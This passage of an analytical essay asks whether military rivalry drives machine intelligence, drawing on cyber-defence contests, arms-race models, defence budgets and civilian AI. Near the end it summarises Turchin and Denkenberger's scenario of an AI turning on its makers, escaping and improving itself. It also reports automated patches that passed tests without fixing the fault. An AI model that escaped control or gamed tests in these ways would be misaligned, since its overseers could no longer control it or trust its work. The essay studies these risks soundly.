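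These requirements conflict. Learning and planning take memory and processing power, and cooperation takes network traffic, all of which could reveal the agent to the malware. The group considered splitting the agent into specialists on different computers, but the specialists would have to exchange a lot of data, and the malware could stop the whole system by disabling one of them. A single complete agent would communicate less but need more resources on one computer. The group did not choose between these designs.

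Only some of the requirements require machine intelligence. A simple program can disguise its name or keep a spare copy of itself. Learning new attack methods and making plans that surprise an opponent are harder, and for these tasks resistance does create a need for intelligence. The need for autonomy comes largely from the demands of the mission, since the vehicle would have no cyber specialist on board even if the malware were crude.

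In 2019 the group knew of no agent with these abilities. It also left difficult design questions for later research, including how agents would negotiate with one another, how an agent would change a plan halfway through, and how it would monitor its own security. A capable enemy would probably exploit these gaps.

### DARPA's contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested machines on a different job, finding and repairing vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them. Its Cyber Grand Challenge ended in August 2016 with a match between seven machines in Las Vegas. Without human help, the machines found and attacked flaws in one another's programs and patched their own. A machine that replaced a program had to take it out of service for a round, so it lost points by patching.

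The programs were small and ran on an operating system that DARPA had simplified for the contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won DARPA's next contest, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The 2016 winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models. Organisers planted flaws in programs such as Wireshark, which analyses network traffic and has 4.9 million lines of code. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

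Together, the seven systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

The planted flaws were not especially difficult. For *SoK*, an analysis of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran simpler tools on the same programs in a laboratory. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash, found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. Two fairly simple AI agents, given inputs that triggered the flaws, correctly patched 31 and 33.

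Language models helped six of the finalists' systems each find between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The models were most useful when the system had information about which lines of code had recently changed, or when an input had to follow a strict format that random alterations would almost never produce. They did worse on flaws hidden behind several steps of encryption, because small reasoning errors accumulated.

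The final ranking, however, depended more on stability than on intelligence. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to stability. The winning system kept scoring throughout, while several others stalled. Two of them most likely stalled because Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied the simpler tools would have finished in the top three.

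Errors in the patches are a more serious problem for defenders. The two simple agents produced many patches that passed every automatic test but were judged wrong by experts (38% for one agent and 46% for the other). Some stopped a program from looping forever by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions, without correcting the cause. One made part of an encoding routine unreachable, and another introduced a memory leak. The more accurate finalists still got 16 to 21% of their patches wrong. An organisation that installed 50 of their patches without checking them would get about eight to ten bad ones.

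The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18 of these and 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 83 more in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take up the technology. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators did not see how it would fit their equipment, some trusted their own staff, and others could not get permission to use it.

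Nobody attacked the systems during the 2025 final, and the planted flaws did not change in response to the programs searching for them. The results are therefore little evidence of how the systems would perform against an opponent who adapts.

### Learning defenders in simulated networks

Researchers have mostly used simulated networks, where a mistake harms nobody, to test agents that fight intruders. In 2021 defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States began a series of public contests called CAGE. The first two used a network of 13 computers in three sections. An attacker with a foothold on one office computer tried to reach and disrupt an important server.

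The defending agent could inspect a computer, remove malware or restore the machine from a clean copy. It lost points for each computer the attacker controlled, and many more if the attacker disrupted the server. It also lost one point for each restoration, because restoring a machine interrupts somebody's work. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means they played many rounds and adjusted their behaviour to improve the score.

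Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to defend a network against two automated attackers. One was given the network's layout and went straight for the server, while the other explored section by section. The agent reliably held off both. It used a separate model trained against each attacker and a controller that chose between them, so its success doesn't show that it could stop a third kind of attacker.

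In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested how well trained agents, including one that had come second in the 2022 CAGE contest, perform when conditions change. All the agents did worse on networks that differed from the one they had trained on. They also did worse overall against an unfamiliar attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than the ones they had trained against. An attacker may therefore gain more from using an unfamiliar strategy than from using a more efficient one.

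This is a problem for the argument that resistance rewards intelligence, because the agents had become skilled without becoming adaptable. They had learned before the contest and then applied fixed policies, but the NATO design is for an agent that keeps learning on the vehicle. An agent built on a language model would have broader knowledge of networks and might cope better with an unfamiliar attacker. These trials do not test that, and their attackers followed scripts, whereas a human intruder or a more capable AI agent would study the defender and change tactics.

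### Chismon's argument about live systems

The CAGE agents had a score to learn from, but real defenders usually do not. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, made this point on 21 September 2026 in arguing that AI helps attackers more than defenders. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with a maxim, which Chismon credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

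An attacker's program can detect when it has succeeded, because an exploit works or the malware makes contact with its operator. Automated tools do well with such clear signals. Defensive work often has no clear point of success, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

Defenders also act on the systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop its business. Chismon therefore thought that a person had to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that Chismon also said some board members would see little difference between an attack and a defensive mistake that shut down the company's computers, except that they would have someone to blame for the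 mistake.

Errors can matter less to an attacker than to a defender, as some invented figures illustrate. An attacker's agent that fails 99 times in 100 will get into about five systems if it tries 500. A defender's agent that examines 10,000 healthy computers a day and correctly leaves 99% of them alone will wrongly disconnect the other 100 every day, and its owner will soon switch it off. The attacker's agent is far less reliable but more useful to its owner, at least against targets that do not notice the failures.

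The DARPA final partly supports Chismon. Finding a flaw gives a defender the same clear signal that an attacker gets, because an input either crashes the program or does not. Patching gives a less reliable signal. Many patches were wrong even though the patched program still ran, passed its tests and no longer crashed on the input that had exposed the flaw, and it took experts to notice the errors.

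His argument is weaker on a battlefield. The NATO group, like Kott and Stump, was willing to risk breaking a friendly computer if that might save the vehicle. Armies may therefore let a defensive agent act alone sooner than a bank or a hospital would. They would probably still want to limit it on networks that carry orders to thousands of people, where one mistake could do more damage than the malware.

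Chismon suggested that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. For riskier uses, the NCSC offers a framework for judging an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Quarantining a suspicious file on one laptop, where somebody can restore it, would be safer on most of these criteria than deleting files across a hospital network. Chismon thought that nobody had yet solved the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use, and he advised organisations not to wait for a solution before improving their security in the usual ways.

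### Cyber Shield and the wave of patches

The NCSC nevertheless plans to build an automated defence for the whole country, called Cyber Shield, which it set out on 7 July 2026. Red agents would probe critical infrastructure for weaknesses while blue agents defended it in real time, both under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* reports that the work was urgent partly because the NCSC expected attackers to be able to automate an entire intrusion soon.

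Training a defending (blue) agent against an attacking (red) one could help supply the missing signal, because whether each red attack succeeded is known. However, the CAGE results suggest that a blue agent trained only against its own red agents may do badly against a foreign intelligence service.

Much of Cyber Shield does not yet exist. The six functions it needs range from automated scanning of British networks, which is already available in some form, to fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which is not. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the NCSC gave no timetable. In May, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, had spoken of having a national capability in operation within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

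One critic of the plan told SecurityWeek that most victims were "failing to get the basics right", such as patching and access control, rather than falling to sophisticated AI attacks. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio pointed to old equipment and slow patching, which would keep the defence from working at machine speed.

AI has already helped defenders find flaws, the earlier stage of the work. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, according to Martin. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new vulnerabilities appear faster than most organisations can fix them.

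Organisations were slow to install patches even before the wave. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that they took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to expose less equipment to the internet and to patch within hours.

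### A model with 100 flaws

A simple model shows who gains when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender patches everything it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p), so the attacker has 100p(1 − p) usable flaws on average.

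| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, patched by the defender | Usable flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | about 1 |

More intelligence on both sides therefore helps the attacker until p reaches 0.5 and the defender after that. When both sides search badly, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender patches few of the flaws the attacker finds. As both get better at searching, the overlap grows until the defender has already patched nearly everything the attacker finds.

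Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found the same pattern in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more, and called the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their other example was a land invasion. A small army defending a long front leaves gaps that even a small attacking force can pass through. If both armies grow, the attacker at first has more troops to send through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to close them. They thought the pattern could help predict the effects of AI where it mainly multiplies what people already do.

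Real software is hard to place on the curve because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. The share of flaws found by one searcher that a second also finds offers a clue, since it equals p under the model's assumptions. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. That would put software before the AI boom near the left of the curve, where better tools on both sides help attackers. The 86% of flaws that DARPA's finalists found would put it near the right, but those flaws were planted, and seven systems were looking for them.

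One side may be better at finding flaws than the other. If the attacker finds each of 100 flaws with probability a and the defender with probability d, the attacker is left with 100a(1 − d) usable flaws. That is 5 flaws if a is 0.5 and d is 0.9, but 45 if the two values are swapped. Giving defenders the best model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can therefore matter more than how good the model is. The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first.

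An average of one usable flaw also leaves the defender at risk, because at p = 0.99 the attacker still has at least one about 63% of the time. Both sides would have to find about 99.9% of the flaws to bring that below 10%. But many intrusions need several flaws in a row, so one may not be enough to do serious damage.

### Slow patching and new code

The model assumes that every patch arrives in time. If only a share s of patches arrive in time, the attacker still has 100p(1 − sp) usable flaws.

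| p | All patches in time | 80% in time | 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 50 |

Slow patching makes little difference when both sides are bad at finding flaws, but it removes much of the defender's advantage as both improve. The number of usable flaws peaks when p is 1/(2s). If half the patches or fewer arrive in time, the number never peaks, and more intelligence on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Whether defenders benefit from better AI therefore depends partly on maintenance windows, testing and permission to restart machines. AI could speed up some of this work, particularly testing, but Chismon's objection applies here too, because someone has to take responsibility for a patch that breaks a live system.

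New code adds new flaws. Suppose AI raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 but also lets programmers write three times as much code, with as many flaws per line. There are now 300 flaws, and the attacker can use 27 of them, slightly more than the original 25. Developers can counter this by searching their code before they release it, when a bad patch won't disrupt users and attackers haven't yet been able to examine the code. They could also write some critical parts so that they can prove certain flaws are absent.

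Older equipment benefits much less. Cybersecurity Dive noted that many infrastructure operators struggle to test patches on their customised devices, and some devices cannot be patched at all. For those, s is zero and the attacker can use every flaw it finds, so any improvement in its tools helps the attacker. Military vehicles that stay in service for decades may be in a similar position, and their crews would then depend on something like the NATO group's agent to deal with malware after it gets in.

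## Is rivalry between states what drives the trend?

A network's defenders respond to attacks that are already happening, but armed forces buy most of their equipment years ahead, for use against a rival they may never fight. Premise 5 describes this buying as an arms race, in which each side's better machines give the other a reason to build better ones. But armed forces may be buying more intelligent machines simply because civilian companies have made them good and cheap, in which case the trend would continue without any rival.

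### The security dilemma

A state that buys weapons to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe, because they can't be sure how it will use them. If they buy weapons in response, the first state may end up poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), takes the definition from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis, who argued that much of what one state does for its own safety will "decrease the security of others".

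Suspicion alone can start the process. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage. Such fears arise more easily over software than over tanks, because a satellite can count tanks but cannot show how well a drone recognises them. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, worried particularly about speed and asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than its own forces, "even if they're bad".

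Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that a state facing the dilemma may sensibly arm even if it expects its rival to do the same, for instance to deter an attack. In other situations a state does better to hold back.

### Richardson's equations

In the 1930s the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the two sides' stocks of arms, the stocks change each year at these rates:

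change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's stock, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of paying for its own arms holds each side back. The last terms, g and h, are grievances, the arms each side would add out of old hostility or ambition even if its rival had none.

Suppose that a, b and both grievances equal 1 and that both sides start with nothing. If both reaction numbers are 0.5, the stocks stop growing when x = 0.5x + 1, which gives 2 units each. If both are 1.2, each side adds 0.2x + 1 a year, so the stocks keep growing, and at an increasing rate.

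| Years | Each side's stock, reaction 0.5 | Each side's stock, reaction 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

The stocks settle whenever k × l is smaller than a × b, so a runaway race can be prevented if just one side reacts weakly. If one side's reaction is 1.2 and the other's is 0.5, their stocks settle at 5.5 and 3.75 units.

The equations also show why a build-up does not by itself prove that rivalry caused it. In the case that settled at 2 units, each side would have held 1 unit even if it had ignored the other, so reaction to the rival accounts for only half the stock.

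The most important thing Richardson's model leaves out is the quality of weapons. It represents each side's arms by a single number, so 10,000 drones that pilots steer by hand count the same as 10,000 equally expensive drones that can recognise a truck. A state whose drones keep failing might build better ones instead of more, but the equations cannot represent that choice. Even when the model predicts a runaway race, it therefore predicts how much states will spend or build, not how intelligent their machines will become. It also leaves out delays, mistaken estimates and other countries.

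### A simulated race between a leader and a laggard

*Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) added quality to the model as a variable. It is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, published by the Dutch research institute TNO. It builds on a computer version of Richardson's equations that researchers used in the 1980s to model the American and Soviet nuclear build-up.

Wilmes simulated two fictitious nations over 30 years. Nation A is richer and starts with more and better autonomous systems, while nation B is poorer but grows faster. Each nation estimates the number and quality of the other's systems, decides how far ahead it wants to be, and adjusts its purchases after a delay. Wilmes ran the simulation 5,000 times with different starting values. A run counted as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years. About 40% of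 the runs were arms races by this definition, and in most of these both nations were racing.

When races occurred, B typically closed the gap with better systems rather than more systems. Wilmes and van Waas (2024) explained in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* that B could advance faster because it was buying the latest technology, while A had a large stock of older machines. For example, if A has 3,000 machines, B has 300 and each buys 300 new ones, the new machines make up 9% of A's fleet but half of B's, so B's average quality rises much faster. A buys more systems as its lead in quality shrinks, and B responds again.

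Wilmes and van Waas judged the winner by multiplying each nation's number of systems by their average effectiveness. Nation A won half the runs without a race but only 26% of those with one. Races were more likely when both nations reacted quickly to each other. Limiting the autonomy of both nations' systems reduced the share of runs with races from 40% to 29%, but it also led the nations to compete on how many systems they had.

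These results depend heavily on the values that Wilmes allowed for each nation, some of which were as follows.

| | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting GDP | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| Annual GDP growth | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Basic number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |

The last row represents ethical standards. Wilmes assumed that A would insist on more human control and would therefore have to pay more people to operate each system, so part of B's advantage came from this assumption. Many other values were estimates. The simulation also left out war, diplomacy, trade and third countries. In two thirds of the races, at least one nation ended up spending more than 46% of its GDP on defence, a level Wilmes considered extreme. The percentages are therefore not odds for any real pair of countries, and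 Wilmes did not present them as a forecast.

For this question, the study's most important assumption is that AI improves at the same pace whether or not the nations race. Wilmes and van Waas justified this by saying that civilian demand largely drives the technology. In the simulation, rivalry can lead a nation to put more of the available AI into its weapons, but it cannot make AI advance faster. The study gives some support to the idea that a lagging state will compete through quality, but it therefore cannot show that military competition creates machine intelligence. The study's measure of quality also combines autonomy with the sophistication of chips and sensors, so this measure corresponds only loosely to intelligence.

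### Does military AI spending amount to an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more comparable rivals must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their competition rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. An outside estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

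Wallace's threshold is a growth rate and 0.7% is a share of spending, so the comparison does not apply Wallace's test exactly. It does show that AI was too small to cause an arms race on this definition, because doubling the Pentagon's AI research in a single year would have increased its whole budget by only 0.7%. But even a small programme can be part of an arms race if the term means any build-up in which each rival mainly responds to the other.

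Scharre accepted much of the worry. He thought states might compete in speed as predators and prey do, each automating more to keep up, until people lost control of the fighting. He objected mainly to the comparison with the battleships before 1914 and the nuclear weapons of the Cold War, on which rivals spent enormous sums.

By 2026 the sums were much larger. The Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given them a separate budget category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. For 2027 it asked for $54.6 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the 2027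 request was in the regular budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that allows the US Senate to pass some budget measures by a simple majority.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a total defence request of $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current year's budget. American spending would easily have passed Wallace's threshold if Congress had agreed. But in November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). The 42% figure implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion,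 so spending might hardly grow.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed adding $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group to the $1 billion in the regular request. The $4 billion total would be about a fourteenth of what the Pentagon wanted, but nearly 18 times what the group received in 2026. The committee's bill would bring defence spending to 3.22% of GDP, which its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes as substantially below the Cold War average. American spending on autonomy is growing very fast, but Scharre is still right that it has not produced the kind of national build-up Wallace had in mind.

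Nobody can say exactly how much of this money pays for machine intelligence. Sherman (2025) found that the $13.4 billion request was spread over 348 budget lines and included remotely operated systems, so an aircraft that a pilot flies by radio counts towards the total. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the larger request for 2027 also covered drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying troops under attack).

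China's spending on military AI is harder to measure because its government publishes a total for defence but no breakdown that would show spending on AI. The announced increase in the defence budget for 2025 was 7.2%, which is above Wallace's rate for normal growth but below the rate for an arms race. Wilmes cites a Chinese plan to "intellectualize" the armed forces by 2035, with an emphasis on autonomous systems. The two countries clearly have similar ambitions, but this does not establish that each is mainly reacting to the other, or that their spending on military AI is growing abnormally fast at the same time.

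Some of the American spending is aimed at China. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to buy large numbers of cheap drones, to counter Chinese forces. But the official who presented the 2027 request justified it by saying drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", and armies can learn that from a war between other countries. Urgency can also come from inside a defence ministry. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, engineers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash and killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the hurry on a funding deadline.

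### Why armed forces are slow to adopt AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz made a different objection to the idea of a race. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which are used throughout an economy, rather than to a weapon such as a missile. The military effect of such a technology depends largely on how organisations use it.

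The aircraft carrier is his main example. The British navy invented it in 1918 but first saw it as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships, in which Britain led the world. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Britain had the technology and dangerous rivals, but these were not enough to make it adopt the more effective use first.

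In Horowitz's theory, an innovation spreads quickly if it costs little and does not disrupt an organisation's main task or its most important people. By this reasoning, armed forces can easily accept a program that sorts drone video, but find it much harder to accept a swarm that makes fighter pilots less important, especially if they already consider themselves the best. Rivalry gives them a reason to change, but it doesn't remove these obstacles.

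By 2025 Replicator was struggling with slow progress, criticism from Congress, and the lack of a permanent home or consistent funding, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work into the autonomous warfare group.

The budget dispute of 2026 partly fits the theory too. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding if reconciliation failed. The Senate committee had other priorities. It moved $5.7 billion for the F-35, a piloted fighter, from the reconciliation request into the regular budget, but only $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The group's work made up 15% of the reconciliation request but only about 4% of the $69 billion that the committee moved.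 The committee may simply have doubted that a new office could spend $54 billion well. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it.

Ukraine adopted AI guidance much faster, within about a year. Horowitz's theory explains part of the difference, because the guidance modules were cheap and left pilots in their jobs. Commanders also saw every day which drones failed. After losing most of a day's drones to jamming, they could not dispute, as they might have in peacetime, that the enemy's jammers worked. Resistance in combat therefore seems to push armies towards machine intelligence more strongly than peacetime rivalry does.

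### Civilian AI as the source

If civilian companies drive the trend, even a country that cannot develop leading AI models should be able to make its weapons more intelligent. Russia is a good test, because it has strong military reasons to want such weapons but limited access to computing power and foreign research.

Bondar found that Russia is not competing to develop the most advanced AI. In its national AI strategy, updated in 2024, the Russian government names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applications. For government and military use, Russian developers adapt open foreign models such as the American Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. The object-recognition program in the V2U drones was also freely available.

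The hardware is mostly civilian as well. Investigators identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and other uncrewed systems, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, despite sanctions and export controls. American firms made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Less than 9% of the components were Chinese.

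Bondar also found that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers integrated AI more successfully than pure defence firms. The companies with both kinds of customer had larger and more varied datasets, could test their software in everyday use, and kept retraining it. For example, a company that sells cameras to farms and cities can collect footage of far more vehicles in different weather than an arms factory can. Bondar worked from public sources and interviews and so could have missed a secret programme, but evidence from the captured drones supports this finding.

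The attackers in the cyber cases also relied on civilian models, such as Claude and DeepSeek Flash. Neither developer had built its model to break into networks, but both models could write and test programs, skills that ordinary customers pay for.

State rivalry might still be driving civilian AI indirectly, since governments subsidise research and want their own companies to lead. Russia's leaders set targets for AI partly for national security. An article on AI and arms races from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that profit drives innovation at the leading companies, which are not building weapons. Profit is the simpler explanation for most of their work, because programming assistants and image recognition sell well without military customers. It is harder to know how much governments would have helped these companies if they had not been worried about one another.

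During the Cold War, Wilmes notes, commercial products often grew out of military inventions, such as satellite navigation. The general claim that military competition produces new technology was therefore more accurate then than it is now for AI, where civilian technology leads.

### What military demand adds

Armed forces create some machine intelligence themselves. Civilian companies have little reason to teach a program to distinguish a tank from an inflatable decoy, to navigate under jamming, or to rebuild malware until security products stop detecting it. These skills matter a great deal in combat, but they are mostly adaptations of skills civilian developers had already created, such as recognising objects in a picture.

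Military demand also affects how soon armies use the AI that is available. Suppose that civilian AI doubles some useful skill every year and that an army's equipment is six years behind. If rivalry pushes the army to cut the delay to two years, its machines become 16 times as skilled as they would otherwise be. After that, they improve only as fast as civilian AI. If the rivalry then ended and the delay returned to six years, the army could keep the same machines for four years, after which they would improve at the old rate.

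These figures are invented, but they show how an army could acquire much more intelligent machines under military pressure while civilian research still produced nearly all the long-term growth in machine intelligence. According to Premise 6, machine intelligence keeps rising while the rivalry lasts. If civilian research determines the rate of growth, machine intelligence would also keep rising after the rivalry ended.

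On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, armed forces seem to take most of the machine intelligence they use from civilian AI rather than create it themselves. Military competition largely determines which civilian AI skills they adopt, how quickly they put them into weapons, and how they adapt them to an opponent. It has contributed much less to AI's general ability to recognise images, write programs or plan a series of actions.

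That could change if armed forces lose access to the best civilian models. Horowitz thought very high computing costs might limit advanced AI to the richest countries and companies, giving early developers a larger advantage. Some companies also restrict their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The Pentagon's 2027 request included $4.2 billion for its own military AI infrastructure, a programme with no earlier funding, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request…*. All of that money depended on the reconciliation bill. If governments pay for such systems and train their own models on them, military demand will account for more of their machines' intelligence than it does now.

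## Does the pressure lead from narrow skills to general intelligence?

If governments do train their own models, they will have to choose between systems that do a few military tasks well and systems that can attempt almost anything. The strong version of the argument predicts that competition will push governments towards the second kind, and that these systems will eventually exceed human ability. Superhuman skill at one task would not confirm this prediction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that an AI agent beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020. That agent could do nothing except dogfight.

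### When a list of skills runs out

A narrow system fails when the enemy does something it has not learned to handle. How much this matters depends on how quickly people can retrain it and how often the enemy changes. Ukraine's listening network needs about a week to learn the sound of a new drone. If Russia introduced a new type every ten weeks, the network would be out of date a tenth of the time, and a cleverer system would hardly be worth the money. If Russia introduced one every week, the engineers would never catch up, and Ukraine would want a system that could work out what an unfamiliar sound probably was without waiting for examples.

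Nobody can list an inventive opponent's moves in advance, so a general ability to cope with new things becomes more valuable as the opponent invents faster. AI may speed up the inventing, as it did for the Russian spies whose AI agents rebuilt their malware after each detection. This is a reason to want broad ability, but that ability need not be superhuman. For example, a soldier who has never seen an inflatable tank can usually work out what it is from close up.

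General models have also become a cheap way to buy many skills at once. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the Pentagon's older AI systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An army that once needed separate programs to translate intercepted messages, sort reports and draft plans can now license one model for all three. This would save money even without an enemy who resists, so armies may acquire general AI for reasons that have little to do with pressure from an enemy.

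### Would superintelligence decide a war?

Some governments may want the most capable AI they can get because they expect it to settle any conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, recalled Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever created AI first would rule the world. They predicted that advanced AI and armed forces would converge. They argued from Omohundro's drives that an AI with worldwide goals would have rivals and need the means to defeat them, while armies would extend their use of AI from drones to logistics and eventually strategy.

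Turchin and Denkenberger also expected the first superintelligence to be a military one. An AI that turned on its makers early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping favours a small program focused on the outside world, whereas self-improvement favours a large one focused on itself. An AI whose owners helped it would not need to escape and could improve faster. They thought armed forces would be the owners most likely to help an AI gain power over other people.

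The last step is the weakest, because a company can cooperate with its AI just as closely as an army can, and may have more computing power and better researchers. Turchin and Denkenberger recognised that companies and universities were leading the race, and that armed forces rarely pay for basic research. They expected governments to take over promising work once its military value was obvious, as the United States did with nuclear physics in the 1940s. In 2026 the Pentagon was still mostly buying access to companies' models.

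*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on what such a race might lead to, written for the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The papers mostly use "artificial general intelligence" for a system that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubted that it would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and computers with no network connection. As in matching pennies, even a superintelligence could not predict a submarine's patrol area if the captain chose it by rolling dice, though it might find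 the submarine with better sensors.

Leaders may race to build general AI even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argued that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects its rival to become invulnerable might spend enormous sums on general AI, or attack before that happens.

### Data, judgement and trust

War is a poor environment for learning because examples are scarce and the enemy fakes some of them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) draws on this to argue, on economic grounds, that greater reliance on AI would make people more important. The article divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, according to a Georgia Tech summary. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the value of the good data and clear judgement about aims that people need alongside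 it, and armies at war are often short of both.

For example, software might estimate an 80% chance that a building is a command post and a 10% chance that families are sheltering inside. To decide whether to bomb it, somebody still has to judge how much destroying the command post is worth and how much risk to the families is acceptable.

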